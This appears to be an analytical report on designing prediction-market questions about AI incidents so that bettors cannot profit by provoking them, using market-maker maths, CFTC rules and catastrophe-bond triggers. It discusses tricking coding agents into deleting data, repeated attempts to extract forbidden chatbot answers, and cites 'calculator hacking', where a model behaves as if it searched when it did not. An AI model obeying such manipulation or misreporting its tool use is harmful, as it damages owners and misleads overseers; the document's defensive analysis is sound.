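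Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. Their main sample runs from July 2025 to 8 April 2026 and includes about eight weeks of the five-minute contract, with 16,073 windows and roughly 243,000 trading accounts. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds of a window rose by about 50%. The increase was far larger in windows where the bet was still close to even. About a quarter of the final price movement in those windows reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the traders were not acting on news.

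The analysis treated the tenth of windows with the largest final imbalance, relative to the rest of the same window, as the most likely to contain a deliberate push. This measure does not use the contract's price or result. In ordinary windows, a side priced at 90 cents or more ten seconds before the close lost 1% of the time. When a large push went against such a side, it lost 34% of the time.

They then labelled as manipulators the 821 accounts that had traded in at least five of the flagged windows and made at least $2,000 in them. These accounts gained $8.2 million in the flagged windows and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the flagged windows.

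These figures cannot show what any trader intended. The researchers chose the accounts because they had made money, so the group must include some lucky or well-informed traders, and this selection partly explains its large total gain. The Binance records give the size and direction of trades but do not link them to Polymarket accounts. Hedging could explain some late trading, although Dai and colleagues argue that it is a poor explanation when the result was almost settled, because a trader then has little left to hedge. The pattern of reversals and upsets is strong evidence that people were pushing the price, but it doesn't prove that any particular account did so.

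Differences in contract design support the same reading. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled in the same way, but the imbalance at its close rose by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. Over a longer window, ordinary trading usually moves the price too far from its starting point for a late push to change the outcome. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the five-minute contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the final 60 seconds. Late pushes against the favourite then no longer won more often than usual. A group of 921 accounts, picked by the same rule from the 79 days before the switch, had made $7.4 million in flagged windows, but made only $8,000 in the 79 days after the 60-second average began. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since accounts picked for past winnings tend to do worse later, and only 323 of them were still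 trading. The change in how often pushes won is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of accounts.

A longer window makes a question about bitcoin's price harder to manipulate, because other people's trades swamp one participant's attempt to move it. It doesn't protect an incident question. Nothing that happens in the following months undoes a deleted database, so a later deadline only gives a participant more time to delete one.

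### Does a provoked failure still reveal a weakness?

Someone could reply that the price is still informative. If a bettor can make a coding agent delete a database to win a few hundred dollars, a thief or a disgruntled employee can do it too, and customers ought to know. On this view, *m* measures the product's security, and an operator who removes it is hiding bad news.

This is partly true. A bettor who tricks an agent into ignoring its owner's instructions has found a real fault, and the price may have been an early sign of it before anyone published the details. But an incident counts just as much towards *m* when the owner of a shell company orders an agent to delete the company's own data, which reveals no fault because an agent that obeys its owner is working as designed.

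*m* also depends on the market's size. If participants can win $500 from a Yes, few will bother to provoke an incident, whereas $500,000 would attract people with more skill and patience. The price would therefore differ even though the product is equally secure in both cases. A buyer comparing two coding agents could wrongly conclude that the one with the larger market was less safe.

Unless the payment rules remove the gain from causing a Yes, the price reflects the probability that something will meet the criteria by the deadline, given that this market exists and pays this much. That probability is useful to someone who trades the contract. But a price of 30 cents is not a reliable guide for an insurer who wants to know how often agents delete databases that their owners meant to keep, or for a security team that wants to know how hard it is for an outsider to make agents do it.

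A low price is more useful to both of them. Since *m* cannot be negative, the organic probability is at most the true chance of a Yes. If Yes trades at 3 cents in an active market, traders collectively expect few accidents and little cheating, even though cheating would pay well. The main exception is a market where holders of No can hide a real incident, as an AI company's own staff might.

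## Comparing the gain from provocation with its cost

An operator can estimate whether provoking an incident would be profitable, even without knowing whether anybody will do it. The *provocation cost* is everything a participant must spend or risk to make the question resolve Yes, including money, effort and expected penalties. A good first test of a draft question is to compare this cost with the largest profit a participant could make. If the profit is larger, the operator should rewrite the question, lower its stakes or drop it.

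### What a Yes is worth to the person who causes it

Small markets often trade through an automated market maker. A common version uses a logarithmic formula devised by the economist Robin Hanson, with one adjustable number, *b*, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. If participants have bought *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts so far, the next Yes contract costs

price = exp(*y*/*b*) / [exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*)],

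where exp is the exponential function. The price rises a little with every Yes contract that somebody buys. Raising it from *p* to *p′* takes *b* ln[*p′*/(1 − *p′*)] − *b* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] contracts, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up what the buyer pays for each contract gives a total of *b* ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p′*)]. If the question resolves Yes, every contract pays $1, so the profit is the number of contracts minus their total cost. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

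profit if Yes = *b* ln(*p′*/*p*).

The price can't rise above $1, so the profit can't exceed *b* ln(1/*p*). With *b* at $1,000 and Yes at 5 cents, this limit is about $2,996.

A participant who might fail should stop buying earlier. With a 90% chance of success, each contract returns 90 cents on average, so contracts are worth buying until the price reaches 90 cents. Starting from 5 cents, the participant would buy 5,142 contracts for $2,251. They make $2,890 if the question resolves Yes and lose the $2,251 otherwise, for an expected profit of about $2,376.

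The same calculation for other starting prices, again with *b* at $1,000 and a 90% chance of success, gives these figures:

| Price of Yes at the start | Ceiling on profit | Stake needed to reach 90 cents | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $693 | $1,609 | $368 |
| 20 cents | $1,609 | $2,079 | $1,146 |
| 5 cents | $2,996 | $2,251 | $2,376 |
| 1 cent | $4,605 | $2,293 | $3,821 |

Provoking the incident is most profitable when traders think it least likely, because Yes is then cheapest. An operator should therefore calculate the ceiling from the lowest price that Yes might plausibly reach, which may be well below the opening price.

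The ceiling is also proportional to *b*. Making *b* ten times larger makes the price harder to move, which better protects the market against someone who only wants to move it, but it also pays ten times as much to someone who causes the incident.

Other traders can raise the participant's total profit by betting No. Suppose they push the price back from 90 cents to 50. The participant can then buy up to 90 cents again and make another $588 if the question resolves Yes. The formula's ceiling applies to one uninterrupted purchase, so total profit can go well above it if No buyers are confident enough to keep betting.

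Larger exchanges usually have an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. A participant who wants Yes contracts buys the cheapest ones first, and each makes a profit of $1 minus its price if the question resolves Yes. Suppose traders offer 1,000 Yes contracts at 6 cents, 1,000 at 10 cents, 2,000 at 20 cents and 1,000 at 40 cents. All 5,000 cost $960, so the participant makes $4,040 if the question resolves Yes. If an attempt to cause the incident has a 90% chance of success, the expected profit is $3,540.

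An order book sets no fixed limit on how much a participant can make. The operator can see today's offers but not next month's, and a patient participant can buy a few hundred contracts a day without moving the price much. The operator can estimate the likely profit from the volume of similar markets, or limit how many contracts one person may hold. If other platforms list the same question, the operator should add up the profit available on all of them, because a single incident, such as a deleted database, could settle the contracts on every platform.

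### What it costs to keep trying

A participant who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose the question asks whether a chatbot will ever produce a certain kind of forbidden answer, and one attempt in 1,000 gets it. A participant who makes up to 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting the answer at least once. At one cent each, all 3,000 attempts cost $30, but the average cost is about $9.50 because the participant stops after the first success. A profit of $2,996 is about 100 times the cost of all 3,000 attempts.

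Cheating could still be profitable even if the developer made the chatbot 100 times more reliable. If only one attempt in 100,000 succeeded, a participant would need about 300,000 attempts, and a budget of $3,000, for a 95% chance of success. But the participant would spend only about $950 on average before stopping.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If a system reliably refuses a request, sending it 3,000 times gains nothing. If there is an even chance that the system doesn't have the fault at all, no budget can raise the chance of success above 50%. The developer may also notice the traffic and close the account. The 95% is therefore not a forecast for any particular product, but operators should still worry about any question where a single rare output is enough for a Yes.

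A careful participant can also make their attempts in private, buy Yes only after one has succeeded, and then publish the result. If none succeeds, they lose only the cost of trying. The main remaining risk to their stake is that the operator will reject the evidence. It is therefore safer to compare the cost with the ceiling of $2,996 than with the expected profit of $2,376.

Attempts cost more on the coding-agent question because each one needs a database and a server, but the owner of a shell company needs only one attempt. Suppose registering the company, renting the server and giving up a weekend cost the owner $600, and they have a 5% chance of getting caught and losing $5,000. The provocation cost is $600 plus an expected penalty of $250, or $850. With Yes at 5 cents, the ceiling falls below $850 only if *b* is less than about $284. If the price might fall to 1 cent, *b* has to be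 less than about $185.

These costs are invented, and a real operator's estimates would also be rough. The operator should estimate the cost for the person who could cause the incident most cheaply, not for a typical user. Millions of people use coding agents, and at least one of them will have an unneeded database from a failed start-up and the time to stage an incident with it.

### Rewards from outside the market

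Provoking an incident can bring other rewards. The person who filed the Moltbook lawsuit may have wanted attention, and a screenshot of an AI system misbehaving can bring a small company more publicity than it could afford. AI developers sometimes pay people who report faults. A participant can also borrow shares in the product's maker, sell them, and buy them back at a lower price after the bad news. If the participant sold $200,000 of shares, a 2% fall would earn them $4,000, which is more than the ceiling in the example above.

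If these outside rewards exceed the cost, somebody has a reason to cause the incident whether or not anyone bets on it. Under the definition used here, such an incident is organic even though it is deliberate. The forecasting question can affect whether the incident happens when the outside rewards fall short of the cost and the bet makes up the difference. An operator should therefore subtract the outside rewards from the provocation cost and compare the remainder with the profit. If publicity is worth $600 to the owner of the shell company, only $250 of the $850 cost remains, and with Yes at 5 cents, *b* would have to be below about $83 to keep the profit under that amount. A market that small is unlikely to attract many informed traders.

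### Holders of No

A participant who bets on No gains if the incident doesn't happen, and some ways of preventing it benefit everyone. For example, an engineer who has bet on No might fix a bug or add a confirmation step before deletions. But the reward is small. Lowering the price of Yes from *p* to *p′* earns *b* ln[(1 − *p′*)/(1 − *p*)] if the question resolves No. With *b* at $1,000 and Yes at 5 cents, the profit is at most about $51, which is less than an afternoon of the engineer's time costs.

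Hiding an incident can be much more lucrative. Suppose rumours of a deletion have pushed Yes to 90 cents, and someone at the affected company knows the evidence will never come out, perhaps because they can make sure of it. They can buy No from 10 cents upwards, for a profit of up to $2,303. The temptation to suppress a report is greatest when most traders think the incident has already happened. Hiding an incident is also easy, since it may only require an employee to keep quiet until the deadline.

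The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the United States, also warned in its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) that people planning an attack on a particular place could buy No to make the attack look unlikely and draw attention away from it. Someone who had found a serious flaw in a coding agent could do the same to keep its customers from worrying. Pushing Yes from 5 cents to 1 cent would cost this person about $1,609 if the incident then occurred, which is little compared with what a thief might steal.

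### When the CFTC presumes against a contract

An operator can use the cost test to check whether cheating would be profitable, but not to decide whether to run a question that narrowly passes or fails. US regulators have faced a similar decision with contracts that depend on one person's behaviour. CFTC-regulated exchanges may list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation". InGame reported that CFTC staff reminded exchanges of this rule in March 2026 and warned about sports contracts that depend on one person or a small group.

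On 22 September 2026, CFTC staff went further with an advisory on "mention markets", which pay according to whether a named person says certain words, attends an event or interacts with someone. The staff now presume that these contracts are open to manipulation. *CFTC flags manipulation risk in prediction market contracts tied to individual conduct* (Randall, 2026) reports that the advisory neither bans them nor creates new legal obligations, but an exchange must show that its safeguards are adequate before it can list one.

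The staff consider four factors, and although nobody wrote them with AI in mind, they are useful questions to ask about the coding-agent draft.

- **Independent obligations.** Does the person who controls the outcome have legal, professional or fiduciary duties that would deter them from manipulating it? An employee of an AI company has a contract and a career to lose. The owner of a shell company has no such duties to anyone who would object.
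- **Outside pressure.** Could somebody else bribe, trick or pressure that person? Plenty of people could be the target here, including every employee who can give instructions to a company's agent.
- **Verification.** Can outsiders check what happened, and is the public watching? The staff expect this to be hard to satisfy for conduct in private settings, and a deletion on a rented server is about as private as an event can be.
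- **Matching controls.** Has the exchange designed its surveillance and position limits for the risks of this particular contract? In *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'* (2026), Randall adds that this includes using public records to identify known insiders. No public record lists the people who could make a coding agent delete a database.

The draft does badly on all four. The advisory doesn't strictly apply, because the draft names no individual. But the staff are concerned about questions whose result one person can decide, and any one of millions of people can decide this one.

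The June proposal covers different contracts: those involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law. The CFTC may bar these if it finds them contrary to the public interest. It approved a final version of the rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026), but the announcement didn't describe the provisions. The factors below come from the June proposal and may differ from those in the final rule.

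Three of the proposed factors concern market integrity. The CFTC would ask whether a contract carries a particular risk of manipulation or disruption, whether it can be settled on clear, objective and publicly verifiable criteria, and whether it encourages people to leak or misuse confidential information. It would separately consider whether the exchange can police the contract and resolve disputes about it, and no single factor would be decisive.

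The coding-agent question probably falls outside this rule too, because accidentally deleting a database isn't normally a crime. A question on whether an AI agent will break into another company's computers is more likely to fall within it, although it's unclear how the rule applies to a break-in that no human ordered. The CFTC proposed to treat a contract on activity that is illegal under federal law as highly likely to be contrary to the public interest, unless the contract refers to general crime rates over time. It reasoned that a contract on a specific crime can give someone a reason to commit it, while a contract on the crime rate for a whole area over a long period generally doesn't. The CFTC also worried that publicity around a contract might lead copycats to commit the crime.

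The same proposal includes an argument for listing doubtful contracts, which is that traders who badly want a contract that a regulated exchange can't offer may trade it on an offshore platform with less supervision and no identity checks. This has some force for AI incidents, since Polymarket took bets on the Moltbook lawsuit within days of the site's opening. But the argument concerns demand that already exists. An operator who writes a new incident question, advertises it and pays for its market maker creates some of the demand, and could avoid creating it by not listing the question.

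### Betting on a stranger's house

Macey and Enriques would presume against listing contracts they call "corruption-prone". The label depends only on whether a participant can materially influence the outcome, directly or through people under their influence, so nobody has to prove that a particular trader meant to cheat. It covers contracts on website outages, cancelled flights and blackouts, which engineers, crew and sometimes "complete outsiders" can cause. AI incidents belong in the same category, and outsiders are often the main concern with them.

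They base their case on the insurance rule of *insurable interest*. People can insure their own house, or the life of someone whose death would cause them a real loss, but they can't buy a policy on a stranger's life. Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774 declared such policies void, and American courts objected to them because they gave the holder an interest in the stranger's early death. The law also doesn't let owners insure a house for twice its value, because they would then profit from a fire. In each case the law removes the incentive by refusing the contract before any harm occurs.

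The rule separates PocketOS, which had a real loss to insure against, from the owner of the shell company, who has none and so should not hold even one Yes contract. For a firm that would lose $50,000 in a deletion, holding 200,000 Yes contracts would be like insuring a house for four times its value.

Requiring every participant to have an insurable interest would be a poor solution, however, because it would exclude forecasters who have no database to lose but may know a great deal about coding agents, making the market less informative. The contract is also poor insurance, since a Yes pays the firm when somebody else's database disappears. Macey and Enriques don't propose such a requirement. They use the comparison to justify refusing a narrow class of contracts, and accept exceptions where the stakes are very low, where cheating is easy to detect or where the contract is useful for managing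 risk.

Their rule of thumb that the danger grows as a contract becomes narrower, since one player can control a pitch but not a season, applies poorly to coding agents. Narrowing a question from "any company" to one named hospital would make it much harder to cheat, because few people have access to the hospital's database. The danger depends on how many people can produce a Yes on their own, and a very broad question can have more of them than a narrow one.

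Their argument for refusal also depends on little being lost by refusing. That is easy to accept for a bet on a referee's next call, but a reliable estimate of how often AI agents destroy data would be worth more, to insurers among others. Refusing the coding-agent draft as it stands would still lose little, because its price would reflect cheating more than accidents, but the operator has a good reason to try rewriting it first.

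### Punishing the cheat instead

Some legal scholars would punish people who abuse the contracts rather than restrict the contracts themselves. Macey and Enriques report that Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh would treat manipulating an outcome as a violation in itself and enforce the rule aggressively afterwards. They also conclude that the law already provides ample tools against insider trading and manipulation. This approach has the advantage of letting honest people keep trading on a question that someone could abuse. Making outcome manipulation a violation in itself would also help with provoked AI incidents, where the culprit may have stolen no information and destroyed only their own property.

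Whether a penalty deters anyone depends on how often cheats are caught. Suppose a participant would make $2,996 by cheating and has a 5% chance of being caught, having to return the profit, and paying a fine. Cheating is unprofitable on average only if the fine exceeds about $57,000. The CFTC's first manipulation case involving a prediction market was against the former congressman George Santos, who had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. He had to return about $17,570 and pay a penalty of $17,500, and was banned from trading for three years. Ignoring the ban, someone facing the same terms would profit on average unless their chance of being caught was above about half.

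Santos was also easy to identify, because only he could decide whether to go. A provoked deletion, by contrast, may happen at a company with no visible connection to the account that placed the bet. Punishment is a reasonable main defence when only a few known people can cause the incident, such as the staff of one AI laboratory. It is a weak defence when any customer can cause it, and weaker still if the platform doesn't know its users' names.

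### Small stakes and the Policy Analysis Market

The best-known dispute over this kind of incentive concerned the Policy Analysis Market, a project funded by the US military's research agency, DARPA, to forecast political events in the Middle East. Its possible subjects included coups and assassinations. The press exposed it in July 2003, and the government cancelled it within days. Tom Daschle, then the Senate minority leader, said it "could provide an incentive to actually commit acts of terrorism". The economist Joseph Stiglitz also saw a moral hazard, meaning that people might gain from causing the harm they had bet on. Macey and Enriques think the objection applies to only some of the contracts. They would refuse one on a biological attack on Israel, an example presented to Congress, but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran.

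Robin Hanson, who had helped design the market, replied that the planned stakes were far too small to make an attack profitable. Defenders of such markets also point out that terrorists could already bet larger sums in the stock market, for instance against airlines, and that a plotter who traded would give the authorities a warning.

Hanson's reply is a version of the cost test, and it is convincing for terrorism. An attack takes planning, accomplices and a willingness to die or go to prison, so a prize of a few hundred dollars makes no practical difference. But the same prize could easily persuade somebody to spend $30 getting a forbidden answer out of a chatbot. Small stakes protect a question only if they are small compared with the cost of causing the incident, which is tiny for many AI incidents.

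The argument about warnings is also weaker here, because a participant who already has a successful attempt on file can buy Yes contracts and publish the attempt within the hour. A jump in the price of Yes on a named product from 5 cents to 60 might prompt the developer to look for a fault, but in this case it would come too late to prevent the incident.

A question on whether an AI system will cause a fatal accident or a national blackout easily passes the cost test, because provoking one would cost far more than any small market could pay. But a participant who was already close to doing it might need only a small extra reward, and the operator's estimate of the cost could be wrong. Macey and Enriques would presume against contracts on events that cause grave harm and have little forecasting value, and an operator should likewise weigh the harm separately. Misjudging a blackout question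 could contribute to deaths, whereas misjudging the coding-agent question would cause some holders of No to lose their stakes and give an insurer a bad estimate.

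## Setting a threshold that one participant cannot reach

The coding-agent draft resolves yes after one deletion anywhere, which is the easiest threshold for a single participant to reach. Suppose the question covered one product whose agents would delete an average of 0.05 production databases before the deadline if nobody cheated. The question would have about a 5% chance of resolving yes, and a participant with one disposable database could raise that to 100%. Covering every product and company doesn't help, because if organic deletions average 20 a quarter, at least one is practically certain and the price is uninformative.

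Questions about the first incident of some kind are even more vulnerable to manipulation, because there is no past frequency to check the price against and the first case attracts press attention, which further rewards causing it. An operator can make a Yes harder to cause by requiring several incidents or more severe ones, though how much harder depends on what the threshold counts.

### What each kind of threshold makes costly

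If a question requires a minimum number of incidents, a cheat has to cause more than one, but the second usually takes less work than the first. Someone who has written a script that rents a server, fills a database and tells an agent to clear it out can simply run the script again. The operator also has to define what counts as one incident, because thirty deletions caused by one faulty update could count as one or as thirty. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor sometimes records composite stories alongside separate events, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on submissions, sometimes puts closely related events under one title.

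A threshold that counts unrelated victims is stronger, because a participant would have to recruit accomplices or commit crimes against strangers to reach it. The criteria have to define "unrelated", for instance as having no common owner, director or administrator, and could require each company to have had paying customers before the question opened. A single fault can still affect many unrelated companies. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers.

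A minimum loss, such as $1 million, rules out the shell company unless its owner can pass off an invented loss as a real one. Duration is less useful on its own, since a company without customers can stay offline for a month without losing money. It works better as a repeated test, such as a high count in each of three successive months, because a cheat then has to keep going, which gives the operator time to notice.

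The last option is to set the threshold as a share of all use, which keeps it out of one participant's reach only if the failure is common. If coding agents carry out 10 million tasks a quarter and delete 20 databases, the rate is 2 per million, and a participant who causes ten more deletions raises it to 3 per million. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more common failure, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Its rate in ChatGPT traffic was 35.2 per 100,000. Over a billion conversations, a participant would have to cause about 48,000 extra cases to raise that rate to 40 per 100,000.

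### Where to draw the line

If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly *n* incidents is *e*^(−*μ*) *μ*^*n* / *n*!, where *μ* is the average. Suppose organic incidents average 20 a quarter and the question resolves Yes if there are at least 30. If no participant provokes an incident, the chance of a Yes is about 2%. A participant who provokes five incidents needs only 25 organic ones, which raises the chance to about 16%. Provoking ten raises it to about 53%. If the threshold were 20 instead, the chance would start at about 53%, and a single provoked incident would add about nine percentage points.

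Let *T* be the threshold, *N* the number of organic incidents and *c* the cost of provoking each extra one. A participant buys *M* contracts at the organic price and provokes *k* incidents. These change the result only if *N* falls between *T* − *k* and *T* − 1, so the expected profit is

*M* × P(*T* − *k* ≤ *N* ≤ *T* − 1) − *kc*.

Cheating loses money on average if

P(*T* − *k* ≤ *N* ≤ *T* − 1) / *k* < *c*/*M*

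for every *k* that the participant could manage. In other words, each provoked incident has to add less to the chance of a Yes than its cost divided by the number of contracts.

If provoking an incident costs $850, as in the shell-company example, a participant needs about 900 contracts to make attacking the one-deletion question on a single product worthwhile. With a threshold of 20 and an average of 20 incidents, the participant needs about 9,600. Raising the threshold to 30 increases that only to about 14,500, because a participant can provoke 14 incidents and add 82 percentage points to the chance of a Yes. If nobody can provoke more than five, an attack at the threshold of 30 takes about 31,500 contracts. A high threshold therefore works best with a condition, such as unrelated victims, that limits how many incidents one person can produce.

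To set the threshold, the operator can estimate the most incidents that one participant could provoke and add that number to the lowest count that organic incidents alone would reach less than, say, 5% of the time. If organic incidents average 20, they reach 29 about 3% of the time. If one participant can provoke at most five, the threshold is 34.

The organic probability of reaching 34 is only about 0.3%, so the question will nearly always resolve No. A forecaster who answers 0% every time will get an almost perfect Brier score without knowing anything about coding agents. The price could still rise noticeably if agents got much worse, since an average of 30 would raise the chance to about 26%. But if agents improved and the average fell to 10, the price would hardly move. With the threshold at 20, the same improvement would cut the chance from 53% to less than 1%.

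A threshold that is too high can make cheating more profitable, because it lowers the price of Yes contracts. Suppose the operator runs an automated market maker with *b* set to $1,000, and each provoked incident costs $200. With the threshold at 34, a participant who can provoke 20 incidents raises the chance of a Yes to 93% and expects to make about $5,300 on the contracts, after which the $4,000 cost of the incidents must be subtracted. With the threshold at 20, no number of provoked incidents would be worth the cost. The higher threshold is safer only if no single participant can provoke 20 incidents.

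### Waiting until the count is one short

These calculations assume that the participant decides at the start of the quarter whether to provoke incidents, but a participant can also wait and watch the count. If the count is 29 with a day left and the threshold is 30, the chance that an organic incident will bring it to 30 is about 20%, and provoking one raises the chance of reaching 30 to 100%. About 1,060 contracts would then cover the $850 cost. The question has in effect become whether "at least one" incident will happen that day. Setting the threshold further from the average makes this situation rarer, but no less profitable when it happens.

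Traders in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract seem to have timed their trades this way. Dai and colleagues found that the jump in late order flow was about 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of windows where the bet was nearly even just before the close. A longer settlement window largely fixed the problem in that contract, but it would not help here.

The operator can remove the jump by paying in proportion to the count. Suppose each contract pays 2 cents per incident, up to $1 at 50 incidents. A price of 40 cents then means that traders expect about 20 incidents. One more incident adds 2 cents whether the count is 9 or 29, so a participant needs 42,500 contracts to cover a cost of $850. As a compromise, the operator can pay in brackets, with 20 cents for every ten incidents. The table compares these designs when organic incidents average 20.

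| What one contract pays | Average gain from 1 provoked incident | From 5 | From 10 | Largest gain from 1 incident at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if at least 20 | 8.9 cents | 36.5 cents | 46.5 cents | $1 |
| $1 if at least 30 | 1.3 cents | 13.5 cents | 50.8 cents | $1 |
| 20 cents per ten incidents | 2.1 cents | 10.1 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| 2 cents per incident | 2 cents | 10 cents | 20 cents | 2 cents |

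An operator could also list a separate yes/no contract for each bracket. That would show more of what traders expect, but the payout would again jump by $1 at every boundary.

The steady payoff loses part of its advantage once traders adjust to it. A trader who knows the true average is 30, when everyone else believes it is 20, gains 20 cents per contract under the steady payoff and about 50 cents with a yes/no line at 30. Honest traders and cheats will both want to hold more contracts to make up for the smaller gain. The protection near the deadline is more robust. The drawback of the steady payoff is that one faulty update affecting 400 companies would raise the payment straight to its cap, unless the criteria count it as a single incident.

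### Triggers in catastrophe bonds

Insurers face a similar choice when they issue catastrophe bonds. An insurer or government, called the sponsor, pays investors interest, and if a stated disaster happens, the sponsor keeps some or all of their money. OECD's *Catastrophe bonds in Asia and the Pacific* describes the main conditions, or triggers, for this payment. One is the sponsor's own insured loss. This matches the sponsor's needs exactly, but it weakens the incentive to keep losses down (moral hazard). It also takes two to three years to pay, compared with about three months for other types. Another is an index of losses across the whole insurance industry, which an independent firm estimates. A third is a physical measurement such as wind speed or air pressure. The last two leave *basis risk*, the risk that the payment won't match the sponsor's real loss.

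Some evidence suggests that the moral hazard is real. Götze and Gürtler (2018), in *Risk Transfer and Moral Hazard*, examined what US insurers spent in each state on legal defence and containing the cost of claims. Insurers with own-loss bonds showed signs of moral hazard before a disaster, and the signs were stronger where the bond's expected loss was higher. They showed none afterwards, when they tended to spend more on handling claims. However, spending is an indirect measure of an insurer's care.

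Investors' losses are harder to interpret. Artemis' *Industry index cat bonds outperformed market post-hurricanes Ian and Irma* reports the investment manager Neuberger Berman's study of bonds from 2002 to 2025. Industry-index bonds on the best-understood disasters had a realised loss ratio of 0.1%, which was 2.8 percentage points below what models predicted. Own-loss bonds generally did worse, which is consistent with moral hazard. But bonds with physical triggers had the largest losses, even though sponsors cannot affect the strength of a hurricane. As a possible explanation, Neuberger Berman points to less familiar disasters that the models may not capture well.

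Sponsors still mostly prefer the own-loss trigger. According to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), it accounted for 81% of the $11.3 billion of bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026, against 15% for industry indices and just over 3% for physical measurements. Investors can accept this because they know who the sponsor is, can ask about its business and can make it bear part of each loss. The operator of an open incident question usually can't do any of these things, so an industry-wide count or a measured rate is a better model for the question than one participant's own loss, even though it matches an individual insurer's losses less well.

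When a catastrophe bond's trigger matches damage poorly, the bond may not pay out after a disaster. In 2024 Hurricane Beryl damaged Jamaica but did not trigger the country's $150 million bond. A risk researcher at Moody's told Fortune that the pressure was "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones" (*Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024). Whether the bond failed is debatable. One commentator argued in Artemis that it behaved as the government expected, and that Jamaica's other disaster funding more than covered the damage. Hurricane Melissa triggered the same bond the following year, and the World Bank (2025) announced a full payout.

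The bond's payout was also partly graded. Artemis reported that the bond paid at least 30% of its value once triggered, rising on a sliding scale to 100%, and the World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond* gives the same range for a new $200 million bond. Those last one or two millibars were therefore worth at least $45 million. That jump is tolerable in a hurricane bond because nobody can lower a storm's pressure, though somebody might tamper with a reading, as apparently happened in Paris. On an incident question, a jump that large would give a participant who was one deletion short a strong incentive to cause one more.

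### Estimating the organic rate

To set a threshold, the operator needs to estimate the organic average, and last year's count is a poor estimate. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. If database deletions grew at the same pace, an average of 20 a quarter would become about 31 within a year. The chance of at least 30 in a quarter would then rise from 2% to about 60%, even if no participant caused any.

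Much of this growth probably reflects heavier use. Trout and colleagues combined several measures of incidents and of use, and found that from 2023 to 2025 incidents grew by roughly 100% a year while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by over 80% over the period. This means the answers to a question about the count and a question about the rate could move in opposite directions. The evidence is rough, because it covers only three years and the incident measure mixes press reports with lawsuits and banned accounts, but the rate still fell in 44 of 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two sources.

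Published counts may also measure press attention more than failures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month and the state had 0 to 22, with a correlation of only 0.123. An operator should therefore estimate the average from the same source that will resolve the question.

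The Poisson distribution itself may be wrong, because one fault can cause many incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a single product can generate many. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more variation around the average. If the average is 20, the chance of at least 30 incidents is above 20% with any of the settings they tried, compared with 2% under the Poisson. The extra variation gives a cheat less influence. At one of those settings, five provoked incidents raise the chance only from 23% to 30%. But an operator who had assumed a Poisson distribution would see questions resolve Yes far more often than expected and might wrongly suspect cheating.

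Where no useful record exists, the operator can start from the model's failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the chance of failure per query. That chance is hard to measure when a failure is too rare to appear in testing.

A query that a model refuses almost every time may still have a small chance, *p*, of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure *p* for each of several hundred queries, keep the ten highest values, and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they extend the line to estimate *p* for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

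The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were that close. The method also worked fairly well for power-seeking and similar choices in multiple-choice tests. But other models wrote the test queries, and the researchers did not test what happens when real users behave differently or attackers adapt.

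An operator can use the same result to estimate how many attempts a participant would need to provoke the failure. If the worst query has a 2% chance of causing it, a participant who finds that query needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of getting the failure at least once. Ordinary users might hardly ever send that query, so a failure can be very rare in ordinary use and still easy to provoke.

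Developers can make closer estimates by replaying real traffic. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. Their largest miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, which was about 21 times as common as the 1.7 per 100,000 they predicted. Assuming that each failure would stay as common as in the previous model was about as accurate overall, but replaying was more accurate for failures whose rates changed substantially. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's recent data.

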